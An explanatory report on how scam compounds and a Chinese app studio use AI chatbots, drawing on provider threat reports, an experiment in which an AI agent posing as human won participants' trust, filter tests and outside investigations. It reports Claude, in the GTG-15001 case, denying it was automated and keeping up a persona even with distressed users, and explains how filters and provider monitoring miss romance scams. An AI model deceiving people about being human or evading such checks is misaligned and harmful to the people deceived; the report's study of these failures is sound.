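In the scams that investigators have linked to compounds, people still handle most of the conversation, usually with a chatbot's help. Software sends some of the first messages, and in one Cambodian case an AI receptionist sent targets flirtatious messages before people took over. The most automated published case, in which a model chatted with thousands of people by itself, involved a Chinese app studio rather than a compound.

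A chatbot can write a message without sending it. When the worker who plays Claire pastes Martin's message into a chatbot and copies out the reply, he still has to read and send each message himself, which limits how many victims he can handle. That limit disappears only when software passes messages between the chatbot and the victims without him.

### A bot that writes for scammers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot that its operators marketed for romance scams. Its more than 10,000 monthly users could choose between several AI models, including Claude, which the operators advertised as a "high EQ model" (good with emotions). Other models made images. The service's own messages were mostly in Chinese, and it helped users write to people in the United States, Japan and Korea. In one exchange that Anthropic published, a user asked the bot to compliment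 a potential victim.

Anthropic was following a lead from an independent researcher, and it linked to *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud. The post calls the service Super-AI and says it had more than 81,000 members, who could use Claude and OpenAI's models for free. The two figures can both be right, because people often stay in a Telegram channel long after they stop using it.

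A presentation accompanying Frank on Fraud's post *SUPER-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025) shows how easy the bot was to use. A scammer who needs a holiday photograph types "S" and "Sydney Australia Scenery" and gets a picture in seconds. To swap a face, he types "FC" and uploads two images. He doesn't need an account with an AI provider or skill at writing prompts.

The bot wrote messages for the scammer to send, but he still had to run the conversation, deciding what to ask for and when to bring up money. Anthropic gives no figures for messages or losses. It suspected that Chinese operations were involved because of the language, but it didn't link the bot to a compound.

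### What insiders say about automation

Inside the compounds, the usual routine is copying and pasting between ChatGPT and the chat with the victim. Of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, fewer than 35%, so at most 11 people, also described experiments with automation. These were of three kinds:

- Models wrote many variations of the "wrong number" text that opens a conversation.
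- Managers collected prompts that had worked well and gave them to the staff.
- In small tests, one worker used a model to answer several victims at the same time.

Only the greetings were fully automated. One insider explained that bots sent them and people took over when someone replied. Software that automates more of the conversation is on sale, and one suite that C4ADS examined offers AI-generated automatic replies on 15 platforms. But none of the insiders reported that a model ran the whole trust-building stage or the whole scam.

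The main obstacle to automation was cost. Insiders interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said that using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. The price of using models has been falling, so this may no longer be true.

A second obstacle is the handover to senior staff, who take the money. Gressel and colleagues write that insiders stressed this handover in all 145 interviews, although the study's appendix counts systematic handovers in 127. By then, the business has spent weeks on the target, and a clumsy answer could waste that work. The senior worker must also notice the victim's doubts, improvise, and keep the fake trading site consistent with what he tells the victim. Insiders considered this stage too important to leave to software.

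Video calls need a person too, but AI can disguise that person. At least 75% of the 34 insiders described synthetic images, voices or video, including short "verification" calls with a swapped face. An all-male team that posed as soldiers kept one laptop with face-swapping software so any of them could appear as the same soldier. A Vietnamese worker said managers sometimes sat her at a similar laptop and told her to pretend to be Chinese or Japanese.

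### An AI receptionist in Cambodia

OpenAI calls the fake dating agency in Cambodia "Date Bait". It was unusual among OpenAI's cases because it used both an automated chatbot and people who typed prompts into ChatGPT. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service, and paid to show them to Indonesian men on social media. A man who clicked on an advert met a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked him to choose a type of woman and relationship from a menu, then sent him to Telegram with a promo code and a link that tracked where he had come from.

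On Telegram, some of the "receptionists" were people using ChatGPT and some were software, and OpenAI doesn't say how many messages came from each. Their conversation became more romantic and sexual, and they invited the man to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". The platform showed "available girls" and a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating invented customers on completing missions and winning prizes.

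Then a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pushed the man through a series of paid tasks. He might have to buy a "VIP card", support his chosen woman in a competition or pay a hotel deposit, and each task cost more than the last. The last step was the "kill", a larger payment that the scammers justified with invented fees such as a "verification deposit". Once he had paid as much as they thought he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

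The receptionist's job was probably the easiest to automate, because it consisted of flirting, offering a menu and passing on a link. If the receptionist said something odd, the scammers lost only a man who had clicked on an advert, whereas the same mistake by a mentor could lose them someone who had already paid three times and was about to pay again. Even so, the scammers tracked the performance of a department called "Reception Team", so they apparently hadn't fully automated reception.

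The scammers also automated some of the office work, including the daily status reports. They calculated each victim's "kill" value themselves and used ChatGPT to put it into the report.

One dollar figure in the case looks ten times too high. OpenAI published a letter in which the scammers told a victim to pay Rp 20,500,000 to correct a fictitious data error, and the caption converts this to $12,000. The real exchange rate was close to 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, so the demand was for about $1,200. The smaller figure also fits better with the scammers' messages, which suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day from hundreds of targets, so a single payment of $12,000 could have exceeded a day's income.

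The letter promised the victim a "35% bonus" of Rp 39,860,000 (roughly $2,300) if he paid. The bonus is nearly twice the payment, so it can't be 35% of that amount. It is 35% of about Rp 114 million, which may have been the balance the platform showed him.

OpenAI based its statement that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month" mainly on the scammers' own unverified claims. It also judged that the targeted adverts were a key reason men engaged, so the adverts may explain most of the AI receptionist's success, even if it handled many conversations.

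### Dating apps with 4,700 invented people

In April 2026, a China-based app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 was using Claude to run the kind of conversations that people handled in Date Bait. The studio was not a scam compound, and nothing in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that it held workers captive.

The studio also used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps for American users, which it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. That averages at most about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day.

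The total is about 169,000 messages a day. Someone who typed one message a minute through a twelve-hour shift would send 720, so matching the software would take about 234 people. This is close to the roughly 260 people who did the chatting in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped.

Each persona ran automatically. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Claude stayed in character in virtually every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few of these, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued as the persona.

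The studio still needed people, so it recruited gig workers and mixed them into the same feed as the AI personas, with about one worker for every three personas. If that ratio held across all the apps, there were some 1,500 workers. They took live video calls and followed users back on social media, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real too. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow.

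Even these workers wrote little themselves. When a user matched with one of them, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. The studio was mainly paying for the workers' faces and social media accounts, since software could write the messages.

The studio's business model made automation easier. Users had a limited quota of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins, so the app could charge them throughout the conversation. They only had to want another message, whereas a romance-baiting scam needs its target to trust the persona enough to make a large investment. The studio therefore didn't need a senior worker to persuade anyone to transfer their savings. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent.

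The case therefore shows that a model can keep thousands of people chatting for two weeks, but not that it can get $60,000 from Martin.

### Can a model win trust by itself?

To address part of this gap, Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a model could build someone's trust over a week and then use it to get them to do something.

The researchers recruited volunteers from the first author's university community and its wider networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main trial, ten dropped out, leaving 22 from 12 countries. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the participants believed both were human. Both partners followed similar agendas based on scammers' playbooks,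 and the conversations stayed platonic.

The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and backup. Every morning, the software gave the model a life story, an agenda for the day, summaries of earlier chats and the last 20 messages. The software made the replies look human by splitting long ones into several texts, adding small typos and delaying them. If the participant went quiet, a second model decided whether to send a friendly message or leave them alone. On the fourth day, the persona had a fever and wrote only short sentences. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend with a productivity app, and on the seventh, it asked the participant to install that app.

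Ten of the 22 participants (46%) did what the AI agent asked, and four (18%) did what the human partner asked. Participants also rated the agent higher for trust, especially on whether they could confide in it, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener".

With so few people, the gap in obedience could be partly luck. Everyone met both partners, so the odds of that depend on how many people agreed to both requests. Two equally persuasive partners would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The p-value of 0.007 in the study's abstract, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a result, is for the trust scores, where the evidence is stronger.

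The comparison was also uneven. The human partners had six hours of training, while a real scammer may have months of practice and a boss who beats him if he fails. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better than these partners. The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the agent recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some people may prefer one to the other.

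A bigger problem is that participants were only asked to install a free app, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Someone who installs an app for a friendly researcher might still refuse to send a stranger $500. Gressel and colleagues chose a harmless request because they couldn't ethically take people's money, and they say that the 46% doesn't predict financial losses. The participants had also agreed to chat every day, so the trial can't show how many strangers would have answered the first message.

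Some of the study's weaknesses, though, suggest that it understates how easily chatbots can fool victims. Most participants had university degrees, and the researchers argue that such people are harder to fool than a typical target. Newer models have since replaced the two that the researchers used. A few participants suspected their partner, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted an excuse. When the agent forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation went on.

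After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to people reinterpreting, in hindsight, oddities they had explained away at the time. That seems plausible, but it also means that someone with a reason to look could have noticed the signs during the conversation.

Asking the partner directly whether it was an AI wouldn't have helped identify it. In a separate test, the researchers gave the persona's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five versions of "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers revealed that the persona was an AI.

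### Why content filters missed the romance

The study's third part tested content filters, which developers can use to check messages for harmful material. Since the researchers couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, they used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long conversations between a scammer and a target, covering only first contact and trust-building. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations. For comparison, the researchers also used GPT-4.1 to write tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. A conversation counted as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

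| Conversations (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The study's abstract reports a 0% detection rate for romance-baiting, although the filters flagged up to 18.8% of those conversations. The researchers checked the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, the Moderation API classified affectionate teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment, so it flagged a scam conversation for a reason unrelated to fraud.

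OpenAI's and Google's filters missed the tax scams as well, because the companies designed them to detect abusive or toxic language. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but it did not flag a scammer asking whether someone had eaten, a message nobody could reliably identify as fraud from its words alone.

None of this measures how often an AI provider catches scammers. A filter in this test checked messages one at a time, while a provider can look at everything an account does. A thousand chats that each look harmless become suspicious when one customer is running all of them under different names. The people behind Date Bait used their accounts both to write love messages and to list victims by "kill" value. In GTG-15001, Anthropic found the operation even though, by its own account, neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible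 in any single exchange.

This kind of monitoring also has limits, because the provider has much less evidence to find when a scammer uses the model only for friendly conversation and keeps his spreadsheets elsewhere.

### Fewer captives or more victims?

If models can take over the chats with victims, compounds might need far fewer workers. Fully automating first contact and trust-building would leave about 40 people in a 300-person division like the one in Myanmar. Gressel and colleagues think a shift toward automation is inevitable. They expect model prices to keep falling and police raids to make it harder to hold captives in large buildings, while software can run from anywhere.

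In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), Ling Li said that AI already wrote and sent the opening messages in some scam centres and might eventually take over the later steps.

A compound's owner could also use the same software to reach more people. Suppose a model lets each of the 260 chat workers handle five times as many targets. The owner could dismiss four-fifths of the workers and earn the same, or keep them all and try to earn five times as much. If he kept them, more targets would reach the final stage, and he would need more senior staff to take their money. The insiders' tests, in which one worker answered several victims at once, would suit either plan.

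INTERPOL officials lean towards the second outcome. In The Straits Times' *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*, they predicted that scam centres would evolve rather than disappear, because AI lets operators expand cheaply and makes them more willing to risk being caught. Stephanie Baroud, an INTERPOL analyst who works on human trafficking, said AI would reshape trafficking but not end it. Criminal networks that no longer need people to type messages could use the same routes to traffic people for other purposes.

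So far, there is little sign that automation is reducing the number of workers in the compounds. Amnesty International identified 86 compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). The figures don't show how many people work in the compounds, and part of the rise may come from large operations splitting into smaller ones. But judging by the interviews, ChatGPT use was already routine during this period.

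Operators are still hiring people for video calls. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation that found adverts for "AI models", people who appear on about a hundred deepfake video calls a day. In a twelve-hour shift, that leaves about seven minutes for each call. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia advertised night work in Pakistan at $4,000 to $5,000 a month. The recruiter also wanted a "real model" in Vietnam. A Cambodian security analyst who has read thousands of such adverts said that this one had the features of recruitment for romance-scam calls. Operators would be unlikely to offer this pay if they trusted software to do the job.

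Some people in the field believe that automation has gone much further. In November 2026, Jorij Abraham, who runs the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit in The Hague, said that the entire process was "completely automated", from finding victims to sending them to fraudulent websites. CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* quotes him but gives no example. His description could fit phishing, in which a scammer may need only one convincing message and a fake login page, but it doesn't fit the insiders' accounts or Date Bait, where humans pressed victims for the money.

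The evidence suggests that AI is currently helping compounds reach more targets, while people still do the work that requires showing a face or involves large sums. That could change quickly if models become cheaper than captive workers, since GTG-15001 has already shown that software can handle the chatting at the scale of a whole division.

Fewer captives would be good for the people recruiters now deceive, but Li thinks it could also make the scams harder to stop. Foreign governments have often pressured Cambodia and Myanmar because their own citizens were trapped there, and they might lose interest. Investigators would also have fewer former workers to interview, and her own study relied heavily on them.

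## What do the chats show about how compounds recruit and control their workers?

Scam compounds also use chatbots to manage their staff. In two of OpenAI's cases, one in Myanmar and one in the Cambodian city of Poipet, users asked ChatGPT for help with matters such as dormitories, fines, debts and recruitment. These requests fit what former workers say about forced labour, but they don't show whether any given worker was free to leave.

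### An office in Myanmar

The first case takes up only a few lines of the October 2025 report on scams. OpenAI banned a scam centre that it judged "highly likely" to be in Myanmar. People at the centre used ChatGPT to write content for their scams, but also to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage financial accounts.

Most of this would be normal in any office. The dormitory list shows that whoever ran the office also decided where the staff slept, but cruise lines and construction firms do this too.

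Some of the users asked about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams. OpenAI doesn't say who asked or why. A manager might have wanted to know his own risk. Survivors told OHCHR that compound operators threatened them with immigration or criminal penalties if they left, so a captive might have asked to find out whether it was safe to go to the police, or a manager might have asked in order to prepare that threat.

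### Four kinds of scam in Poipet

OpenAI published much more about the second case, in July 2026. After a lead from WhatsApp, it banned a network of accounts that OpenAI said was "very likely" in Cambodia and probably in or around Poipet, on the Thai border. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) instead places the network in Preah Sihanouk, a coastal province.

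The network ran four kinds of scam at the same time. Some users ran romance-baiting scams that led to fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold, and others kept up long romantic conversations under false identities. A third group posed as staff of online gambling platforms and offered fake bonuses and winnings. In the fourth kind, scammers impersonated the police and told people they had committed serious crimes and had to pay a fine.

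The scammers generated images to support their stories, including legal notices, share purchase confirmations and screens from gambling platforms. Victims had to pay to unlock a reward, activate an account or settle a fine, and then send a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

OpenAI concludes that organised groups rarely stick to one type of scam and use whatever story they think will work. That makes sense for a business that depends mainly on workers who can chat, since the same worker can pose as a girlfriend one month and a policeman the next, using the same chatbot to translate. The network's messages suggested that it had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

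### Adverts for "chatters"

Users in Poipet also made social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in the city, with flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits included. The adverts targeted people in Bangladesh and India, according to The Hacker News, and offered a base salary of $800, presumably a month, plus $100 for "full attendance".

The modest pay may be deliberate. Experts told OHCHR that criminal groups have learned that very high salaries make applicants suspicious, so they now match the pay to the job. The job title is also close to the truth, since the recruit will spend the day chatting.

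An advert often isn't enough to persuade someone to move abroad. In a small OHCHR survey of 19 survivors, seven said someone they knew and trusted had recruited them, and another seven had first heard of the job from someone they trusted. The other five had found it through their own search on social media.

Adverts can still play a part when a friend or relative is involved. One Thai woman's partner forwarded her a Facebook post about a restaurant job. A friend with a regular job in Cambodia then told her that the recruitment process resembled the one the friend had gone through. A chatbot can help produce a convincing post, but in cases like this the recruit's friends supply much of the reassurance.

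OHCHR also cites evidence that criminals use AI to search social media for people with money or job troubles and then try to recruit them. OpenAI reported nothing like this in Poipet.

Some recruiters are captives themselves. The Poipet users translated discussions about recruitment incentives, and survivors' accounts suggest what these incentives might be. One survivor was told he could earn $300 to $500 for each new person. Another heard managers announce rewards of up to $2,000 at morning assemblies. A third had to find two people to take his place before he could leave, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a job advert may be a captive trying to get out.

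### How debt bondage works

In debt bondage, a person must work to pay off a debt, but the creditor controls the terms and can keep the debt from ever being paid off.

Suppose Rafiq, a hotel waiter from Bangladesh, answers an advert for a chatter job that offers $800 a month and a free flight. When he arrives, a manager takes his passport and says he owes $3,000 for his flight, visa and recruitment.

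In the first month, the manager deducts $400 for a missed target, $100 for lateness and $50 for a painkiller. That leaves $250 of Rafiq's wages. He gets $100 in cash, and the other $150 reduces his debt to $2,850. In the second month, he misses a bigger target and is fined $700. The manager also charges him $250 because his visa expired while the manager held his passport. These charges exceed his wages by $150, so after two months of work he has received $100 and owes $3,000, the same as when he arrived.

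Rafiq is invented, but survivors described similar charges to OHCHR. Everyone interviewed had faced escalating deductions, and none had received the full salary they were promised. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. One person had to pay more than $3,000 to settle a "bill" before he could leave, and another was asked for $4,500.

Debts at home can add to the pressure. One man's family had mortgaged their farm and pond and taken out a bank loan to pay a recruiter $3,000. Even if he could leave the compound, his family might lose its land.

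The Poipet users kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, which Rafiq's manager would also need. They also translated discussions about work permits and visa overstays. A worker whose visa has expired has another reason to stay, because he could be arrested and fined if he leaves.

Legitimate employers also lend money to staff and deduct repayments from their wages. To tell a scam compound from a legitimate employer, an investigator would need to know how large the fines were, whether the debts ever shrank, and whether workers could leave once they had paid, but OpenAI didn't publish any of these details.

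Other conversations make the innocent explanation less likely. Some referred to apparent detention, attempts to escape, and the criminal liability of people forced to work in scams. The references to detention are less clear than those to escape, since they could mean being locked in the compound or held by police after a raid.

### Who was typing?

OpenAI says it can't determine any particular individual's circumstances from these conversations. It calls them consistent with public reporting on trafficking in the region and adds that people who carry out scams can be victims too.

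A user's tasks don't prove whether the user is a supervisor or a captive. Someone who records fines is probably a supervisor, and someone who translates love messages may be a captive. But captives may also have to do a supervisor's work. One Bangladeshi survivor told OHCHR that he was ordered to beat other workers.

OHCHR treats anyone deceived, coerced or threatened into crime in the compounds as a trafficking victim and says the person's consent is legally irrelevant, so asking who came willingly doesn't help much either.

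### Should the provider ban the account?

The case for a ban doesn't depend on whether the person writing Claire's messages is a prisoner or a volunteer, because Martin loses the same $60,000 either way.

Banning a captive worker's ChatGPT account does not free him, and it could make his situation worse. A survivor from Sri Lanka said that people who missed monthly targets were held in water for hours. There is no published case of a ban leading to punishment, but a worker who relies on ChatGPT to write to Americans could miss his target without it.

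Anti-trafficking researchers have considered a similar problem for other suppliers. *Minimizing risks of criminal exposure to scam compounds in corporate supply chains* (Kennedy and Southern, 2026) warns that refusing service can be impractical, illegal or unethical. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, internet access and fuel to five areas of Myanmar. Local residents lost these services too, and the criminal groups appeared to find ways to keep operating.

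A chatbot ban is much more precise than a power cut because a provider that has identified the right accounts can close them without affecting people near the compound. The possible harm to captive workers is a weak reason to keep helping the scam, though it is a reason to do more than ban the accounts.

### Should it tell the authorities?

Reporting a compound could lead to a rescue. In February 2025, some 7,000 people were released from scam operations along the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. An AI provider may also have information that the police lack, such as dormitory lists or internal announcements. Kennedy and Southern suggest that investigators can use large deliveries of drinking water to help estimate how many people are about to arrive at a compound. A dormitory list would give a better estimate, and the announcements might name the managers.

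The two researchers advise companies to include forced criminality (crimes people commit under coercion) in their trafficking policies. They also want companies to train staff to raise concerns, share information across industries, and comply with law enforcement requests. Their guide is mainly for suppliers such as utilities and delivery firms, but the advice would suit an AI provider too.

But corrupt officials who receive a report could warn the compound's managers, and the workers could remain captive. Survivors told OHCHR that compound operators learned of raids in advance and moved or hid workers.

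Workers who get out of a compound may be detained again. OPB's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that Cambodian authorities have consistently treated people leaving compounds as irregular migrants and detained them without access to lawyers or embassies. The country's only available shelter for trafficking victims was full and had a waiting list of hundreds.

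Some also face prosecution at home. Aid groups in Thailand reported helping 34 victims who had been arrested after leaving scam centres, some of whom spent years in detention. A Thai court cleared eight of them in July 2025.

Under the non-punishment principle, states shouldn't prosecute trafficking victims for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. The principle is part of a Southeast Asian treaty on trafficking, and regional guidance issued in June 2025 applies it to online scams. But the principle protects a worker only if officials recognise him as a victim, and they often don't.

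The International Justice Mission (IJM), an anti-trafficking group, has studied the links between forced scamming and the sexual extortion of children. In an account of this research, Thomson Reuters calls on online services to make accounts harder to create and to detect fraud better. It leaves the police to tell trafficked workers from organisers. That seems sensible, since the police can interview people and a chatbot company can't, but it means workers depend on officials who often get this wrong.

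### What the companies' policies say

The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) observes that technology companies' own rules often develop faster than legal ones, or even replace them. AI providers' rules are therefore very important in these cases, but they contain little about coerced users.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit scams and other illicit activity and let users appeal enforcement. They have no separate provision for an adult who is forced to break the rules. An appeal would do little to help a captive, because at best it would restore the account he is forced to use.

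Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits scams and the facilitation of human trafficking. Its commitment to report cases to the authorities covers child sexual abuse material and minors at risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. OHCHR found that recruiters had targeted children as young as fourteen, but the commitment might not cover a child forced to run scams.

OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it contacts the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A supervisor's message about a planned beating might meet that test, but a list of debts probably wouldn't. The post discusses users who might commit violence, but not users who are in danger from an employer.

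It does say that ChatGPT gives people in distress details of local crisis services. A similar message could help a captive who asks how to escape, but it could also expose him, since survivors describe being watched constantly at their desks.

In the Poipet case, OpenAI banned the accounts and also shared "relevant indicators" with other companies and "relevant authorities". It didn't say which authorities, whether the information identified individual workers, or whether anyone was rescued or arrested.

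A careful report would focus on the location, the managers and the money. It would warn that the workers may be trafficking victims and leave out their names unless the recipient needed them for a rescue. The provider could also contact an anti-trafficking group or the workers' embassies, especially if it had reason to distrust the local police. None of these policies sets out such a procedure.

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires any government's legal demand for user data to be consistent with international human rights norms, which could give OpenAI grounds to refuse a request aimed at punishing trafficking victims. OpenAI normally notifies users before it hands over their data. In a compound, that notice could alert the boss, but OpenAI can withhold it if sending it would put someone in danger.

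The chats could also help a former worker defend himself in court, because a record of his debts and fines would support his claim that he was forced to scam. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days at a government's request and extend that by another 90. But its policy isn't meant for requests from users or criminal defendants, so the worker's lawyer would need another way to get the records.

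## What have outside investigations found that the companies' reports do not show?

Investigators outside the AI companies have found scam software with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and other models built into it. They have also traced one victim's money to a compound in Myanmar. The companies' reports contain little evidence of either kind. The outside investigators can't see OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat logs, so they worked from leaked files, software code, phone data and interviews.

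### The AP and FRONTLINE investigation

The Associated Press and FRONTLINE, a documentary series on American public television, carried out the largest investigation, which the AP reported in *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). The reporters obtained tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs from scam centres. They interviewed 58 scam victims and three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries, and analysed scam software with C4ADS, a research group in Washington.

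Reporters from the Associated Press and FRONTLINE also studied 202,013 internet connections from devices at four compounds in Myanmar. The anti-trafficking group IJM obtained the records from commercial advertising data, according to the AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. Each record included a device's coordinates, which placed it in a compound, and its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The reporters matched the IP addresses to internet providers using a database from Scamalytics, a fraud-prevention company. About one in five connections ran through a company registered in the United States.

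This method ties activity to a particular site, whereas OpenAI usually names only a country. IJM found that some devices active in KK Park shortly before Myanmar's military raided it in October 2025 were active in a new compound near Hpakalu by January 2026. But the data cover only devices that share their location, and they don't show what a worker typed or whether he used a chatbot.

### The software between the worker and the model

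The best evidence about the compounds' use of AI began with a screenshot. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, answered an online advert for tourism jobs in Thailand and ended up in Tai Chang, one of the four compounds. There he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each target fall in love. He told the Associated Press that he typically chatted with more than 100 people at once during a shift, while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks. After about a month, he paid 500,000 rupees ($5,300) for his release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026).

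Koorimannil smuggled out a screenshot of the program he had used, and the investigators identified it as KT, short for Kongtian Intelligent Customer Acquisition. They also identified 007TG, a suite of 13 products that a former scammer had described as a "one-stop shop". *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined KT's main program and two programs from 007TG.

| Program | What it offered | AI models and services built in |
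|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Chats from 14 platforms in one place, translation in over 100 languages, and chat logs that supervisors could read in Chinese | ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and Papago for translation; GPT-4 and Gemini as chatbots |
| SCRM Champion (007TG) | Chats from 15 platforms, automatic and suggested replies, and a system for tracking targets and passing them between workers | OpenAI's models, possibly with others |
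| CloudSeven (007TG) | Random screenshots of workers' screens, records of their hours and reports on their behaviour | More than 20 models and model providers, including Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen |

KT's role-play chatbot, which runs on GPT-4, seems especially useful for a long scam. It stores a worker's notes about a profession and uses them to suggest replies. If Claire were supposed to be an eye surgeon, Martin's scammer could load notes about cataract operations and have an answer ready when Martin asked about her day. The scammer could also ask KT's Gemini chatbot a technical question without leaving the program.

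Koorimannil had a simpler job, cutting and pasting replies from scripts his bosses had generated. The software let him do this in many chats at once.

A program like KT probably also hides its users from the AI provider. When a worker types into KT, the request most likely reaches OpenAI through an account that KT's developers control, mixed with requests from their other customers. That would make KT a reseller of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could still read the messages, but it would have trouble telling which scam business they came from, or which came from an honest exporter who had bought the same program. Most of the compound cases OpenAI has published involve ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so those cases may leave out much of this traffic.

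The developers marketed KT and 007TG as tools for Chinese businesses seeking customers abroad, and some buyers may have used them that way. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud company, listed SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its marketplace. But both developers advertised heavily on Telegram, and KT's websites carried testimonials from people who probably don't exist. KT also claims to belong to a Singaporean company that Di Girolamo couldn't find in Singapore's company register.

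### What the code can't prove

CloudSeven's code shows that the program could send requests to Claude or Grok, but not that a scam compound ever used it to do so. This matters most for the claim that AI helps bosses monitor captive workers. Di Girolamo writes in his study's summary that CloudSeven uses its 20-odd models to generate reports on employees, but he later explains that a separate file handles the monitoring and that he couldn't determine which models, if any, that file uses. The evidence on SCRM Champion is a little stronger. Its developers advertised performance reports on workers and analysis of targets' emotions, and Di Girolamo thinks OpenAI's models probably produced both.

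TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that wallet records linked 007TG to at least four scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. The payment records don't show how much of that money 007TG helped the networks earn. A network that pays for translation software may have stolen most of its money before it bought the software, or through a team that never used it.

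007TG closed in December 2025. Its operators blamed hackers, but police pressure is another possible reason.

### How the AI companies replied

OpenAI and Google told the Associated Press that they had robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their tools. The reporters found no evidence that either company had broken the law. Using information from the reporters, OpenAI also found and banned three accounts that it said had been using its models to support online scams. Its own monitoring had apparently either missed them or not yet led to a ban.

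OpenAI's reply doesn't make clear who held the three banned accounts, so the ban's effect is uncertain. It would hardly have affected a compound if the accounts belonged to three workers, but if KT relied on them to reach GPT-4, the ban could have interrupted the work of every KT customer.

### What 50,000 targets means

Koorimannil's records list about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, including a pastry chef in Turkey, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. He targeted all of them within a month.

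Reaching 50,000 people in a month means contacting about 1,700 a day, or more than two a minute through a twelve-hour shift. The worker can't have courted them all. Even if he had started chatting with 100 new people every day, that would come to only about 3,000 in the month. The other 47,000 or so probably received an opening message and never answered. The Associated Press calls all 50,000 "victims", but the number measures how many people one worker could reach with this software, not how many lost money.

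### What Okindo's account adds

Duncan Okindo described a much slower method at KK Park in an account Reuters published in September 2025. He found American estate agents through their adverts on property websites such as Zillow and approached dozens of them a week. According to Insurance Journal's version of the article, he worked in a large room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT.

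Okindo's bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money. That is 14 a week, or more than one in four if he approached 50. Few cold approaches work that well, even with a fluent chatbot. Okindo said the bosses humiliated, beat and shocked workers who missed their targets. When someone brought in a large sum, the bosses ordered workers to pound drums.

OpenAI told Reuters that its models refuse requests that break its anti-fraud rules and that its investigators cut off violators, but it declined to comment further on what Okindo described. Refusals would have done little to stop him, since asking about the housing market in an Alabama town doesn't break any rules.

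### Following one victim's money

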